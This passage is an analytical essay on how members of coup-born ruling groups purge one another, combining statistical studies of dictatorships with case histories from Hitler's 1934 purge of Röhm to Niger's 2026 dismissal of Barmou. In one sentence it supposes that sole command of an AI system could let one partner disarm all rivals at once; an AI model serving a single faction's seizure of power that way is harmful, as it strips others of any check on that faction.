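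Gaafar Nimeiry used such a window in Sudan and only narrowly succeeded. He took power in May 1969 with a group called the Free Officers. In November 1970, about eighteen months later, he dismissed three of the group's original members from the cabinet and from their military posts. Sudduth describes these dismissals but wrongly dates them to a few months after the coup. One of the three, Major Hashem al-Atta, staged his own coup in July 1971 and held Nimeiry prisoner for three days. But other officers refused to join him and loyal troops fought back. Nimeiry recovered power, had the coup's leaders executed, and ruled until 1985. Al-Atta did what a dismissed partner in the model has reason to do, and he failed for the reason Sudduth gives, that too few others followed him.

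A failed coup can also give the leader a temporary opportunity to move against partners, because it shows that the leader has enough support to survive. Koga estimates that a failed coup raises the yearly chance of a military purge by about 7 percentage points at first and 5 points six years later, with no clear effect after eight years. The Iraqi government's retirement of 250 officers after Kazzar's coup attempt in 1973 fits this pattern.

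The argument is less convincing when several partners lead the coup together. Success then shows that the group as a whole had enough support, but not which member the troops would follow in a quarrel. On 18 July 1968 an Iraqi officer could see that Arif had fallen, but he had little way of knowing whether al-Bakr or al-Nayif would win a fight between them. The opportunity to move against the others goes to whichever partner can persuade the army that the victory was his. Sudduth's model avoids this problem by starting with one man already recognised as leader, the first among equals.

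### What 438 dictators did

To test the theory, Sudduth collected news reports and country histories on 438 leaders in 111 dictatorships between 1969 and 2003. For each year that a leader held office, she recorded whether he had dismissed, replaced or demoted officers or civilian heads of the security services, such as interior ministers, who could use armed force against him. She counted a removal only if its target was a popular rival, a critic of the leader's policy or a suspected plotter, and she left out the punishment of people who had openly resisted the leader's own coup. Of about 3,200 leader-years, 320 contained a purge, or 303 if we exclude removals of people for their ties to the overthrown government.

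Leaders who came to power by coup were most likely to purge at the start. Other dictators were least likely to purge at the start and became more likely to do so later. In both groups, the estimated chance of a purge stays below 15 per cent in any single year. The differences are easier to see as odds, meaning the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it does not. Sudduth's main estimates imply the following odds for coup leaders, where 1 would mean the same odds as for other dictators:

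| Year in office | Odds of purging | Odds of purging, narrower count | Odds of falling to a coup |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.0 | 2.4 | 0.3 |
| 3 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 0.7 |
| 6 | 1.4 | 1.3 | 1.0 |

In his first year, a coup leader had about three times the odds of purging and a third of the odds of falling to another coup. The difference in purges is statistically clear for about five years, and the difference in coups for only two or three. These estimates suggest that new coup leaders are unusually safe, which fits poorly with the older view that they purge because they are in unusual danger.

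The window for purges seems to close slowly. Between the first year and the sixth, a coup leader's odds of purging fall by between a third and a half, depending on whether the estimate accounts for his earlier purges. On the narrower count, which comes closest to purges of partners, they fall by only a sixth to a third. The gap between coup leaders and other dictators in the table narrows in large part because the other dictators purge more as they settle in. A partner who has survived the first two years of a new regime has not escaped most of the danger.

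If leaders who survive long enough become irremovable, as Svolik's theory holds, the risk of a coup should fall with time in office. In Sudduth's results, it does fall for dictators who came to power by other means, but for coup leaders the odds of being overthrown roughly double between the first year and the sixth. The odds could still fall later, once a few survivors had established themselves. Sudduth's main equation cannot show this because it only allows the risk to move in one direction. She also tried equations that allow it to change direction, but they fitted the data less well.

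In another test, which did not depend on coups alone, Sudduth estimated each leader's chance of being overthrown in each year and compared it with the usual level in his country. When the chance was unusually low, leaders purged more and were more likely to remove men of the highest rank. The estimate is based partly on how the leader took power and how long he had held it, so the test reuses some of the same evidence and supports the theory less than it appears to.

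Koga studied a different way of guarding against coups, in which a government builds up armed units outside the regular army. In data on 201 countries from 1968 to 2003, governments relied less on such units after years of high coup risk, as the theory predicts, but the effect was tiny. A rise in the yearly risk from zero to 10 per cent was associated with a drop in these units' share of ground forces from 37 to 35.7 per cent.

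Estimates of how common purges are depend heavily on what counts as one. *Purging Militaries* expands Sudduth's data and corrects some of the original entries. The new version covers 566 leaders in 116 countries from 1965 to 2005 and contains 1,007 purges. It also includes removals for incompetence or crime, because dictators often give those reasons for removing a rival. By this wider definition, there was an average of about 25 purges a year for every 100 dictatorships in most regions, and 18 in Latin America. Both versions cover only soldiers and security chiefs, so they don't count purges of civilian partners.

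### The delay before a purge takes effect

In Sudduth's model, a purge reduces the colleagues' chance of success in the second period but not in the first. They learn that the leader is removing them while they still have their full strength. Only this delay in the purge's effect restrains him. Sudduth defends this assumption by pointing out that a dismissed general still has friends in the barracks the next morning, while his replacement needs time before the troops will obey him.

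In October 1999, Pakistan's prime minister, Nawaz Sharif, dismissed his army chief, Pervez Musharraf, while Musharraf was abroad and could not easily respond. He appointed Ziauddin Butt in his place, but Musharraf's supporters in the army refused to take Butt's orders. Within 17 hours of the announcement, the army had occupied the main state buildings across the country, arrested both Sharif and Butt, and declared that Sharif was no longer in office. Sharif was an elected prime minister, so he had no recent coup of his own to make officers hesitate to resist him.

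Several other leaders made similar mistakes. In Uganda, Milton Obote tried to weaken his army commander, Idi Amin, who kept the support of most of the army and overthrew him in 1971. Argentina's president Roberto Levingston owed his office to a military junta. In 1971 he tried to force one of its members, the army commander Alejandro Lanusse, to retire, and Lanusse and the heads of the navy and air force removed him. In Guinea-Bissau, President João Bernardo Vieira set off a civil war in 1998 by dismissing his chief of staff, Ansumane Mané. Moving at the wrong time can clearly be disastrous, but we can't judge from these cases how often it is, because a dismissal that brings down a government is much better known than one that nobody resists.

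The delay is a reasonable assumption for a whole officer corps. Sudduth grants that killing many officers at once could weaken the rest immediately, but she considers such purges rare and possible only for a leader whose secret police already obey him completely. But a seizure group may have only four or five members, and one partner can arrest two others in an afternoon. The delay would also disappear if one partner could remove the others and their means of resistance at the same time, as sole command of an AI system might allow.

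The Baathists did something close to this in July 1968 with ordinary soldiers. Al-Daud, like Musharraf, was abroad when his colleagues moved against him. But Sharif had sent an unfamiliar general to take charge of an army loyal to Musharraf, whereas the armoured brigade the Baathists relied on was already under one of their own men. They seized al-Daud and al-Nayif on the same day.

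## How purges of fellow seizers have been carried out

The Baathists had a loyal brigade at hand in July 1968, but most people who have turned on their partners had to find soldiers or police who would act for them, offer them something in return, and keep the victims from resisting in the meantime. Some kept rewarding these helpers for years afterwards.

### Hitler, Röhm and the army

In the Night of the Long Knives, Adolf Hitler ordered the killing of the leaders of his own party's militia. He had attempted a coup in Munich in 1923, but he came to office by appointment. On 30 January 1933 Germany's president, the elderly field marshal Paul von Hindenburg, made him chancellor in a coalition in which conservatives held most ministries. One of these conservatives, Franz von Papen, had pressed for the appointment and became vice-chancellor, expecting to control Hitler. By mid-1933 Hitler had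 sidelined parliament and eliminated every other party. The takeover was gradual and partly legal, but it left a few Nazi leaders in control of the state.

Ernst Röhm had done a great deal to bring the Nazis to power. As an army captain after the First World War, he stored illegal weapons for right-wing militias, and during the failed coup of 1923 his men occupied the War Ministry in Munich for sixteen hours. From 1931 he ran the Sturmabteilung (SA), the party's brown-shirted private army, which fought Communists in the streets and broke up rivals' meetings. After Hitler became chancellor, SA men served as auxiliary police and helped crush the opposition. Röhm was one of the few people who still called Hitler by his first name.

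Hitler had less use for street fighters once the Nazis had suppressed their opponents, but the SA kept growing. At the start of 1934 it had about three million members, while the Treaty of Versailles limited the regular army to 100,000. Many members had expected jobs and a redistribution of wealth, and Röhm spoke openly of a "second revolution". Early that year he sent the defence minister, Werner von Blomberg, a memorandum demanding that the SA take over as the country's ground forces and that the army be reduced to training the SA.

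The officers stood to lose their profession. They regarded the SA as an undisciplined mob, and reports that it was hoarding weapons alarmed them. The army answered not to Hitler but to Hindenburg, who was 86 and in failing health. Hitler meant to succeed him as head of state, which would be difficult if the generals objected. He also needed professional officers for the much larger army he planned to build. By a common account, he offered the commanders a bargain aboard the warship *Deutschland* in April 1934. He would reduce the SA and leave the army as Germany's only military force, and they would support him as Hindenburg's successor.

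Röhm had three million men, more than anyone else in Germany, but they had little training and few heavy weapons, and most of them thought of themselves as Hitler's followers rather than his. His power in the junta model was therefore much less than the size of his force suggested.

Hitler first tried a settlement. On 28 February 1934 he brought the army and the SA together and made Röhm sign a pledge recognising the army's supremacy. After Hitler left, Röhm said he would not take instructions from "the ridiculous corporal". Hitler did nothing for months, apparently unable to decide, while other Nazi leaders prepared to move against Röhm. Hermann Göring, the premier of Prussia, saw Röhm as a rival for command of the armed forces. Heinrich Himmler wanted independence for the SS, the smaller and more disciplined force he led, which was still formally part of the SA. On 20 April Göring gave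 Himmler control of the Gestapo, the Prussian political police. By May their staffs were drawing up lists of people to kill and bargaining over the names. One man could add an enemy if he spared a friend of the other's.

In June Hitler came under pressure to act against Röhm. In a speech at Marburg University on 17 June, Papen warned against a second revolution. Four days later Hitler visited Hindenburg's estate, where Blomberg told him that the president was ready to declare martial law and hand the government to the army unless Hitler dealt with Röhm. Hitler thus had to choose between two allies, Röhm and the army, and only the army could remove him. Meanwhile, Himmler and his deputy, Reinhard Heydrich, forged evidence that France had paid Röhm 12 million marks to overthrow Hitler, and showed it to senior SS officers on 24 June.

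### The killings of 30 June to 2 July 1934

The army left the killing to others but made it possible. It went on alert on 25 June, supplied the SS with weapons and transport, and stood ready in case the SA resisted. On 28 June Hitler telephoned Röhm's adjutant and ordered the SA's leaders to meet him two days later at Bad Wiessee, the Bavarian spa where Röhm was on sick leave. As their superior, Hitler could order his victims to gather instead of having to track them down, as conspirators normally must. The SA was also about to begin a month's leave, with Röhm's agreement.

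Hitler flew to Munich before dawn on 30 June. At the Bavarian interior ministry he tore the insignia off the uniform of August Schneidhuber, the city's police chief and an SA leader, because SA men had rampaged through the streets that night. He then drove to Bad Wiessee with SS men and police. They reached the hotel between six and seven, hours before the meeting, found the SA leaders in bed, and arrested them. Other SS men waited at the railway station for the leaders still on their way. At ten o'clock Joseph Goebbels, the propaganda minister, telephoned Göring in Berlin with the codeword *Kolibri* ("hummingbird"), and the squads there set out.

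The SS and the Gestapo did most of the killing, with help from Göring's own police battalion. A firing squad shot six SA leaders in the yard of Stadelheim prison in Munich. At the Lichterfelde barracks in Berlin, SS men gave prisoners "trials" of about a minute and then shot them. The police caught Karl Ernst, who led the SA in Berlin, as he was about to board a ship for his honeymoon. This is hard to reconcile with the official story that he and Röhm were about to seize power. Some of the prisoners died shouting "Heil Hitler" because they believed the SS had turned against Hitler too.

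Hitler hesitated for another day over whether to have Röhm killed. On 1 July he sent Theodor Eicke, commandant of the Dachau concentration camp, and another SS officer to Röhm's cell with a pistol and a single cartridge. They gave Röhm ten minutes to shoot himself. "If I am to be killed, let Adolf do it himself", he answered, and they shot him.

Röhm had some warning. Rumours of a clash between Hitler and the SA had gone round Berlin for months. On 28 June the German Officers' League expelled him, and the next day the party's newspaper printed an article by Blomberg declaring that the army stood behind Hitler. At the end of May, friends in the army had told two former chancellors, Heinrich Brüning and Kurt von Schleicher, that their lives were in danger. Brüning left the country and survived, but Schleicher thought the warning was a bad joke. Röhm seems to have understood that the generals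 and Himmler were his enemies but to have kept trusting Hitler to restrain them.

### Who else died, and how the killings became legal

Many of the dead had never belonged to the SA. Once the squads were out and nobody was stopping them, their masters could easily add more names. Gunmen shot Schleicher, Hitler's predecessor as chancellor, and his wife at their home. The squads also killed Schleicher's associate General Ferdinand von Bredow and Gregor Strasser, once among the most important men in the Nazi party. The SS killed Gustav von Kahr in revenge for his help in putting down the coup of 1923. The dead also included Papen's secretary, Herbert von Bose, and Edgar Jung, who had written the Marburg speech. Papen himself spent several days under arrest, after which Hitler sent him to Vienna as ambassador. The SS killed a music critic, Willi Schmid, because it had mistaken him for someone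 else.

Nobody knows exactly how many people died. German newspapers and radio at first named only ten. On 13 July Hitler told parliament that 77 had died, of whom 61 had been shot, 13 had resisted arrest and three had killed themselves. The Gestapo's secret list later grew to 83. Heinrich Bennecke added two names when he published that list in 1964, which gives the figure of at least 85 that historians commonly use. A more recent count has 89 certain deaths. Émigrés in Paris claimed 401 but could name only 116. A figure of more than 1,000 came up at a trial of two of the killers in 1957, but most historians think it far too high. The police also arrested more than a thousand people.

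On 3 July the cabinet passed a one-paragraph law declaring the measures of the previous three days "legal as acts of self-defence by the State". Franz Gürtner, the justice minister who drafted it, was a conservative and not one of Hitler's old followers. Carl Schmitt, the country's leading legal scholar, published an article defending what Hitler had done. Because Hitler controlled the state, Röhm had no court to appeal to, and Hitler could obtain his legal authority three days late.

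The purge did Hitler little immediate harm. The officer corps applauded it almost unanimously, although two of the dead were generals. When Hindenburg died on 2 August, Hitler took over the presidency without opposition, and the soldiers swore an oath to him by name. The SA survived under Viktor Lutze, who had spied on Röhm, but it never threatened anyone in power again.

Hitler had promised the army that it would be the only military force, but within weeks of the 1934 purge he made the SS independent, and he allowed it to build its own armed units. Erwin Planck, a retired captain, had warned General Werner von Fritsch, the army's commander, that anyone who stood by would sooner or later meet the same fate as the victims. Early in 1938 Hitler forced out both Fritsch and Blomberg after scandals that Göring and the SS had helped to stir up. The charge against Fritsch was false. Hitler then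 took command of the armed forces himself. The generals may have lacked the foresight that the junta model assumes, but in 1934 the SA was threatening to take their jobs, and the SS did not yet look like a rival.

### Robespierre's threatened colleagues

Maximilien Robespierre was the strongest member of France's ruling group, but he fell in Paris in July 1794 because he had frightened too many of the others at once. He was the best-known member of the Committee of Public Safety, the twelve-man body through which France's elected assembly, the Convention, governed during the revolutionary wars. That spring he had helped send two groups of former allies to the guillotine, including Georges Danton. In June he backed a law that denied counsel to defendants before the Revolutionary Tribunal, and many deputies feared that it also removed their own protection from arrest.

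On 26 July 1794, Robespierre told the Convention that there was a conspiracy among its members and on its committees. Deputies called on him to name the conspirators, and he refused. This gave any deputy with something to fear a reason to act, because he could imagine that he was one of the accused. Joseph Fouché, who had good reason to think he was, is said to have spent weeks telling other deputies that they were also on Robespierre's list. In Saddam Hussein's purge of 1979, by contrast, an informer named the accused, so everyone else in the hall had a reason to sit still.

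They had one night to organise. The next day deputies shouted Robespierre down whenever he tried to speak, and the Convention voted to arrest him and four others. But the Commune, the city government of Paris, was on his side, and so was François Hanriot, who commanded the city's National Guard. The Commune's supporters freed the prisoners that evening and brought them to the city hall, where several thousand guardsmen had gathered with cannon. For a short time some of Hanriot's gunners stood outside the Convention and could probably have taken it.

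The guardsmen outside the city hall received no order to act. The Convention declared Robespierre and the other escaped men outlaws, so they could be executed without trial, and put the deputy Paul Barras in charge of collecting troops. During the night, most of the 48 city districts that had supplied the guardsmen sided with the Convention, and the men outside the city hall drifted home. Barras's force walked in at about two in the morning, and Robespierre was guillotined that afternoon with 21 others.

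Jean-Marie Collot d'Herbois and Jacques-Nicolas Billaud-Varenne, two members of the Committee, had turned on Robespierre to save themselves, but this protected them only briefly. They had shared in the same repression, and after his death they had nobody else to blame for it. In April 1795 the Convention voted to deport them to French Guiana, where Collot soon died.

### Nasser's slow removal of Naguib

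Gamal Abdel Nasser carried out his purge over more than two years and killed nobody. Nasser, a lieutenant colonel of 34, led the Free Officers, the secret group that overthrew Egypt's King Farouk in July 1952. Its members were young and unknown, so they had recruited Mohamed Naguib, a respected general of 51, as their public face. Naguib became prime minister and then, in June 1953, Egypt's first president. He was very popular, and he came to think he should have the powers that went with his titles.

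Nasser concentrated on the army. When Naguib became president, Nasser's closest friend, Abdel Hakim Amer, rose in one step from major to major general and took command of the armed forces. Naguib objected to the appointment but could not prevent it. Nasser became interior minister, which gave him control of the police.

Nasser still moved too early. In February 1954 Naguib resigned after demanding a veto over the ruling council's decisions, and the council accepted his resignation and confined him to his house. Crowds came out to support him. More seriously, officers of the cavalry, which had the tanks, rejected the decision, and within two days the council had to bring him back as president.

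Nasser used the following weeks to find out who had opposed him. In late March the council announced that it would dissolve itself and allow political parties to return. Officers who had taken part in the coup feared they would have to answer for it under a civilian government. Transport workers then went on strike against the return of the parties. Khaled Mohieddin, the council member closest to the cavalry officers, later reported Nasser as saying that the strike had cost him 4,000 pounds. The council withdrew its promises. Nasser became prime minister in April, removed the disloyal cavalry officers, and sent Mohieddin abroad. In October a member of the Muslim Brotherhood shot at Nasser and missed, and the government accused Naguib of links with the Brotherhood. When the council dismissed Naguib on 14 November, no tanks came out to support him. He remained under house arrest until after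 Nasser's death in 1970.

Naguib had more warning than any of the other victims here, including an earlier attempt to remove him, but he could do little about it because he had admirers in the army and no command. To get rid of him, Nasser had given control of the armed forces to his friend Amer, who filled them with his own clients. When Nasser tried to reduce Amer's power in 1962, senior officers took Amer's side and Nasser backed down. He managed to dismiss Amer only after Israel had destroyed much of the Egyptian army in June 1967. Amer died in custody that September, by suicide according to the government.

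### The chairmen of the Derg

The Derg (Amharic for "committee") began in June 1974 as a body of about 120 junior officers and ordinary soldiers elected by Ethiopia's military units. It deposed Emperor Haile Selassie in September. Like the Free Officers, it wanted a respected general at its head, and it chose Aman Andom, who was not a member. Aman soon quarrelled with the Derg over its plan to send more troops against rebels in Eritrea and over the fate of the old regime's officials. In November he withdrew to his house and appealed to army units for support. Before any acted, the Derg sent troops to arrest him, and he died in the gun battle that followed. That night the Derg's soldiers also shot dozens of imprisoned officials and officers.

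General Teferi Banti became the next chairman, with two vice-chairmen, Major Mengistu Haile Mariam and Major Atnafu Abate. Mengistu was the more forceful of the two, and by late 1976 several of his colleagues had decided to limit his power. In December they persuaded the Derg to reorganise itself in a way that gave Teferi more formal authority and Mengistu less.

Teferi and his allies had not changed the palace guard. Its commander, Lieutenant Colonel Daniel Asfaw, was loyal to Mengistu, and the Derg's leaders worked in the palace. On 3 February 1977 Mengistu's men seized Teferi and several of his allies there and shot them. Mengistu announced that they had been preparing a coup. An officer from the losing side killed Asfaw the same day. Atnafu had stayed out of the fight and kept his post as vice-chairman, but Mengistu had him executed in November.

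Teferi's group demoted Mengistu without disarming him, so he could see that he was losing and still had the means to respond. Khrushchev had feared the same risk with Beria. Mengistu gave his targets no warning, and he needed only a small force because they all came to work in the same building. He ruled for another fourteen years, but the army remained a threat to him. In May 1989 many of his senior generals tried to overthrow him while he was abroad. He had the surviving coup leaders shot, and two years later rebel armies drove him out.

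### Sudan's two armies

Abdel Fattah al-Burhan and Mohamed Hamdan Dagalo, known as Hemedti, each brought a complete army to their partnership. Burhan commanded Sudan's regular forces. Hemedti led the Rapid Support Forces (RSF), a paramilitary group that grew out of militias from the Darfur war and had its own recruits, gold business and foreign backers. In April 2019 both men helped remove the dictator Omar al-Bashir, whom they had served. They then shared power with civilians until 25 October 2021, when they arrested the prime minister and took over. Burhan headed the ruling council and Hemedti was his deputy.

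Neither Burhan nor Hemedti could dismiss the other, because neither man's troops would have obeyed his partner. They could tolerate this while the two forces remained separate. In December 2022, they signed an outline agreement with civilian politicians under which Hemedti's RSF would become part of the regular army. The army wanted this done in about two years, and the RSF wanted ten. A long delay would leave Burhan with a growing rival, but Hemedti would have no protection once his men took orders from Burhan's generals, whatever Burhan had promised him.

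Both sides moved troops into and around the capital for weeks, so neither could surprise the other. Fighting began in Khartoum on 15 April 2023, and each side accused the other of firing first. In May Burhan removed Hemedti as his deputy by decree. This had no effect on the RSF, which by then held much of the capital. The army recaptured Khartoum only in March 2025, and that October the RSF took El Fasher, the last big city in Darfur outside its control. The war has driven more than ten million people from their homes.

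Burhan and Hemedti remained partners for eighteen months after their coup, longer than an unequal pair can last in the junta model, perhaps because neither could tell which of them was stronger. Their case also shows that being well armed does little to help a partner if the other is well armed too. Hemedti was not purged as Naguib and Teferi were, but the result was a civil war.

### Niger after the mutiny of 2026

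In July 2023 General Abdourahamane Tchiani, the commander of Niger's presidential guard, used it to overthrow the president. On 11 September 2026 he replaced the head of the armed forces, Moussa Salaou Barmou. ABC News' *Niger’s junta leader appoints new head of military following mutiny* (2026) describes Barmou as a junta member who had held the post since the coup. State television gave no reason for the change. Four days later Deutsche Welle's *Niger* (2026) relayed an unconfirmed report that Barmou was under house arrest. Noude (2026), in *Niger : le général Barmou, figure du putsch de 2023, limogé*, calls him a figure of the 2023 coup, though his part in planning it is less clear than in the case of Röhm or Naguib.

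The dismissal came two weeks after a mutiny. On the night of 28 August, soldiers took hostages at an air base in the capital, Niamey, and fired on sensitive sites. Most of the mutineers were young, and some came from the regions where jihadist groups had inflicted the heaviest losses. allAfrica's *Mali* (2026) attributes their anger to a divided army, in which the presidential guard gets the best equipment and the safest postings while other units fight at the front. The guard stayed loyal but struggled to retake the base until Russia's Africa Corps joined the fight on the ground and from the air.

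Koga's finding that purges become more likely after a failed coup fits what followed. An opponent of the government told Deutsche Welle that the government had detained about forty officers and non-commissioned officers. Tchiani's survival had shown that the guard and the Russians would fight for him, but it had shown much less about the rest of the army. According to the Al Jazeera Centre for Studies' *Niger Coup*, other units' loyalty was less certain during the mutiny, and Tchiani now has to purge forces he also needs to fight the jihadists.

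Barmou's removal may therefore have been partly a concession. His successor, Mamane Sani Kiaou, had commanded troops in two of the worst-affected regions and had just toured the main garrisons to restore cohesion. allAfrica doubts this will be enough, since replacing the chief of staff does not give soldiers the ammunition and reinforcements they lack.

Tchiani has kept his former colleague within reach. In neighbouring Burkina Faso, Ibrahim Traoré overthrew the junta leader Paul-Henri Damiba in September 2022, but Damiba went to live in Togo. In January 2026 Traoré's government accused him of directing a new plot from there. AP's *Togo says it has extradited Burkina Faso’s former junta leader* (2026) reports that Togo handed him over after being assured that he would not face the death penalty.

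### The armed people who had to obey

All of these men needed other armed people to obey them, and those people could refuse. Egypt's cavalry officers refused in February 1954 and kept Naguib in office for nine more months. In Paris, the guardsmen decided the outcome by going home. Formal authority could not replace this obedience, as Burhan's decree and the Derg's reorganisation showed. Hitler's law legalising the killings came only after the SS had carried them out.

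The need for obedience protected the victims less than one might expect, partly because the people who had to obey could be deceived. SS officers saw forged evidence that Röhm was a traitor, and Mengistu described a massacre as the defeat of a coup. A guard who believes such a story thinks he is defending the government against a plot. Others obeyed because they expected to gain. Göring and Himmler wanted things that Röhm had or was blocking, and Amer received command of an army.

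These purges also took fewer helpers than the victims' titles would suggest. Röhm nominally led three million men, but Hitler needed only some SS and police units, provided that the army stood aside. Mengistu needed part of a palace guard. Still, neither could have acted alone, and each depended afterwards on armed men who had learned how a leader can be removed.

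## How often partners are purged, and which ones

Historians write about Röhm, Naguib and Teferi because their colleagues removed them. They write much less about members of ruling councils who quarrel occasionally and eventually retire, so a collection of famous purges cannot show how common purges are. Goldring and Matthews make a similar point about North Korea in *The Logic of Autocratic Purges*. Kim Jong-un's execution of his uncle in 2013 drew a lot of attention, but it was not the usual way for a dictator to get rid of a colleague. Purges can also be undercounted because some forced departures pass for voluntary ones, as when al-Bakr told Iraqis in 1979 that he was resigning for his health.

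### 289 members of 32 ruling bodies

A better estimate needs a list of partners that somebody drew up without regard to what became of them. The study in which Goldring and Matthews classed al-Bakr, Ammash and al-Tikriti as key plotters comes closest to this. They compared a list of dictatorships with a list of coups to find the dictatorships that began with a regime-change coup. Between 1946 and 2020, 147 dictators came to power in this way. For a sample of them, Goldring and Matthews identified the body that really made policy, whether a junta, a cabinet or a party's politburo, and traced everyone who sat on it under the first leader. This gave them 289 people on 32 bodies between 1948 and 2000. (The bodies had only 31 leaders, apparently because Ignatius Acheampong of Ghana ruled through two in succession.)

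The bodies are not a random sample. They were chosen to cover a range of regions, periods and types of regime, and to have enough sources to follow each member's career. Five bodies account for 126 of the 289 people, and Iraq alone accounts for 33. Dropping any one body changes the results little, so no single country explains them, but nobody can say how well the sample represents the regimes outside it.

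Goldring and Matthews counted a junta member as purged only if the dictator expelled him from the ruling body and he lost every other post that carried political power at the same time. If he left the junta but kept a cabinet seat, they recorded a demotion. They had separate categories for deaths in office, voluntary and forced resignations, and members who left because the leader or the whole regime fell. By this definition, leaders purged 31 of the 289 members, or 10.7 per cent. Adding five men who resigned under pressure raises the figure to 12.5 per cent.

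| Type of member | Members | Purged | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Military or security, key plotter | 82 | 14 | 17.1% |
| Military or security, not a key plotter | 114 | 4 | 3.5% |
| Civilian, key plotter | 9 | 1 | 11.1% |
| Civilian, not a key plotter | 84 | 12 | 14.3% |
| All key plotters | 91 | 15 | 16.5% |
| All others | 198 | 16 | 8.1% |

The last row corrects a misprint. In the published table, the combined column for members who were not key plotters repeats the military figures, 4 of 114, and leaves out the civilians. Key plotters faced about twice the risk of other members, but the misprinted column would put it at almost five times.

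Among soldiers and security chiefs alone, those who had helped to lead the coup were purged at about five times the rate of those who joined the junta without having played a large part. But the second group had only four purges, so a few cases make a large difference. If forced resignations count as purges, the figures become 15 of 82 for the leaders and 7 of 114 for the others, and the ratio falls to three to one.

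### How firm the difference is

These percentages do not adjust for how long each man served or whom he served under, so Goldring and Matthews ran a regression on 763 yearly records. It compares members under the same leader and adjusts for their length of service, the size of the body, failed coups and earlier purges. They estimate that the chance of being purged in any one year was 6.4 per cent for military key plotters, 0.5 per cent for other military members and 4.9 per cent for civilians who had not been key plotters.

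The main term in the regression measures how much more a leading part in the coup raised the risk of being purged for soldiers than for civilians. The estimate is 8 percentage points, but it is statistically weak, partly because the comparison depends on only nine civilian plotters. If there were no such difference, chance would produce an estimate this large between five and ten times in a hundred, and researchers usually want fewer than five. When Goldring and Matthews compare military plotters directly with other military members, the difference meets that standard. This result is firmer than the estimate for the main term, although it rests on no more than 18 purges.

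They had expected civilian key plotters to be in the most danger, because these civilians had proven they could plot and a ruler who depended on the army could more easily do without them. But leaders purged only one of the nine. Five of the others were Communist ministers in Czechoslovakia, where a party rather than an army took power in 1948 and the ministers went on running the country. Another was a friend whom Valentine Strasser, the junta leader in Sierra Leone, needed to manage the cabinet.

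The remaining two were Afghans. Babrak Karmal lost his Politburo seat in 1978 and went to Prague as ambassador, much as Ammash had gone to Moscow. But Karmal stayed on the party's Central Committee, so he does not count as purged. Hafizullah Amin stayed in office and later had the leader, Nur Muhammad Taraki, killed. Nine people, most of them in unusual positions, are too few to settle whether the prediction was wrong in general.

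### Purges after the first leader

Goldring and Matthews stopped tracking each ruling body when its first leader left office. In Iraq that was 16 July 1979, six days before Saddam's mass arrests. Their data therefore record the five council members among the condemned as having left because the leader changed, not because they were purged.

Many of the other records are short. Twelve of the 31 leaders lasted less than a year, and the record for a ruling triumvirate in the Dominican Republic begins and ends on the same day. Each member has about three and a half yearly records on average. A risk of 6.4 per cent a year adds up to 18 per cent over three years, which is close to the 17.1 per cent in the table. Over ten years it would add up to 48 per cent if it stayed constant, but coup leaders purge somewhat less as time passes.

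An earlier study, Goldring and Matthews's *To Purge or Not to Purge?* (2021), covers longer periods. It examined 572 members of the ruling bodies of 16 regimes and followed most of the regimes to their end, including Iraq to 2003 and the Soviet Union to 1991. It recorded who belonged to the ruling body on the day the regime began, though not who had plotted the takeover. Leaders purged 46 of the 145 founding members (31.7 per cent) and 45 of the 427 people who joined later (10.5 per cent).

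In the study of 32 bodies, 191 of the 289 members were founders, but only 82 of those founders were key plotters. The 16 regimes also include some that did not begin with a coup, such as Nazi Germany and the United Arab Emirates. The higher figure may partly reflect these differences, but it suggests that many purges happen after the shorter records end. The longer study also found no clear difference between soldiers and civilians, so military men without a leading part in the coup may not be as safe as the table suggests.

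### Dismissal, exile, prison or death

Goldring and Matthews also recorded the worst punishment that each purged member of the 16 regimes suffered within three years of leaving office:

| Purged members | Dismissed only | Exiled | Jailed | Executed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Founders | 12 | 9 | 23 | 2 | 46 |
| Later members | 16 | 1 | 8 | 20 | 45 |
| All | 28 | 10 | 31 | 22 | 91 |

Half of the purged founders were imprisoned or, like Naguib, held under house arrest. Goldring and Matthews argue that this is the safest choice for a ruler who has removed a powerful colleague. A colleague who is only dismissed remains free to plot. In Angola, President Agostinho Neto expelled his interior minister, Nito Alves, from the party's Politburo but did not detain him. Alves launched a coup in 1977, and his men killed seven senior hostages before it failed. Neto then had him executed.

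Killing colleagues can endanger a ruler, because the survivors may think they are next. The International Commission of Jurists estimated that Francisco Macías Nguema of Equatorial Guinea had ten of the twelve ministers in his first cabinet murdered. In 1979 his nephew Teodoro Obiang, the deputy defence minister, overthrew him and had him shot.

The statistics support only part of this argument. Rulers were clearly more likely to jail a purged founder than to execute him, but there is no clear sign that they preferred prison to exile. The count of two executions also understates how many founders were eventually executed. Grigory Zinoviev and Lev Kamenev sat on the Soviet Politburo in 1922 and lost their places there in 1926. Stalin had them shot ten years later, too late to be counted under the three-year limit.

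### When the partners remove the leader

Partners in a seizure of power may also remove the member who becomes their leader. The usual evidence is Svolik's count in *The Politics of Authoritarian Rule*, in which coups removed 205 rulers, popular uprisings 32, and foreign intervention 16. Coups account for about two-thirds of his cases, but he left out rulers who died in office or handed over power by an established procedure. Egorov and Sonin nonetheless repeat that share as if it described authoritarian rulers in general.

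His definition of a coup is also broad and includes removal by any insider, from a member of the ruler's inner circle to an army officer. The soldiers who overthrew Kwame Nkrumah in Ghana in 1966 count as insiders, although they were never his partners in taking power.

*The Rise Predicts the Fall* (Sudduth and Bell, 2018) covers 773 rulers who took office in dictatorships between 1950 and 2016. It separates regime-change coups from reshuffling coups, in which members of the ruling group replace the leader but keep the regime. Reshuffling coups removed 83 of these rulers, and another 19 lost office against their will through a legal process, such as a decision by the junta. Colleagues thus removed 102 rulers, which is 13 per cent of the total and 38 per cent of the 270 who did not leave voluntarily or die a natural death.

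Sudduth and Bell agree that a successful coup shows how much armed support the new ruler has, but they expect this to deter only outsiders, who would have to defeat those supporters, and not the ruler's colleagues, who are among them. Their results fit this argument. Rulers who came to power by regime-change coup had about one-sixth the odds of falling to another regime-change coup as rulers who had not come to power by coup. Their odds of falling to a reshuffling coup were about the same as the other group's, though the true odds could be half as high or more than twice as high.

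Sudduth's earlier finding that new coup leaders are unusually safe from coups therefore needs qualifying, because they seem to be protected mainly against outsiders. A partner who replaces the leader may be in even more danger. Rulers who came to power in a reshuffling coup had about 2.2 times the odds of losing power in another reshuffling coup. Some of this difference may be because ruling groups that have split once were already prone to splitting.

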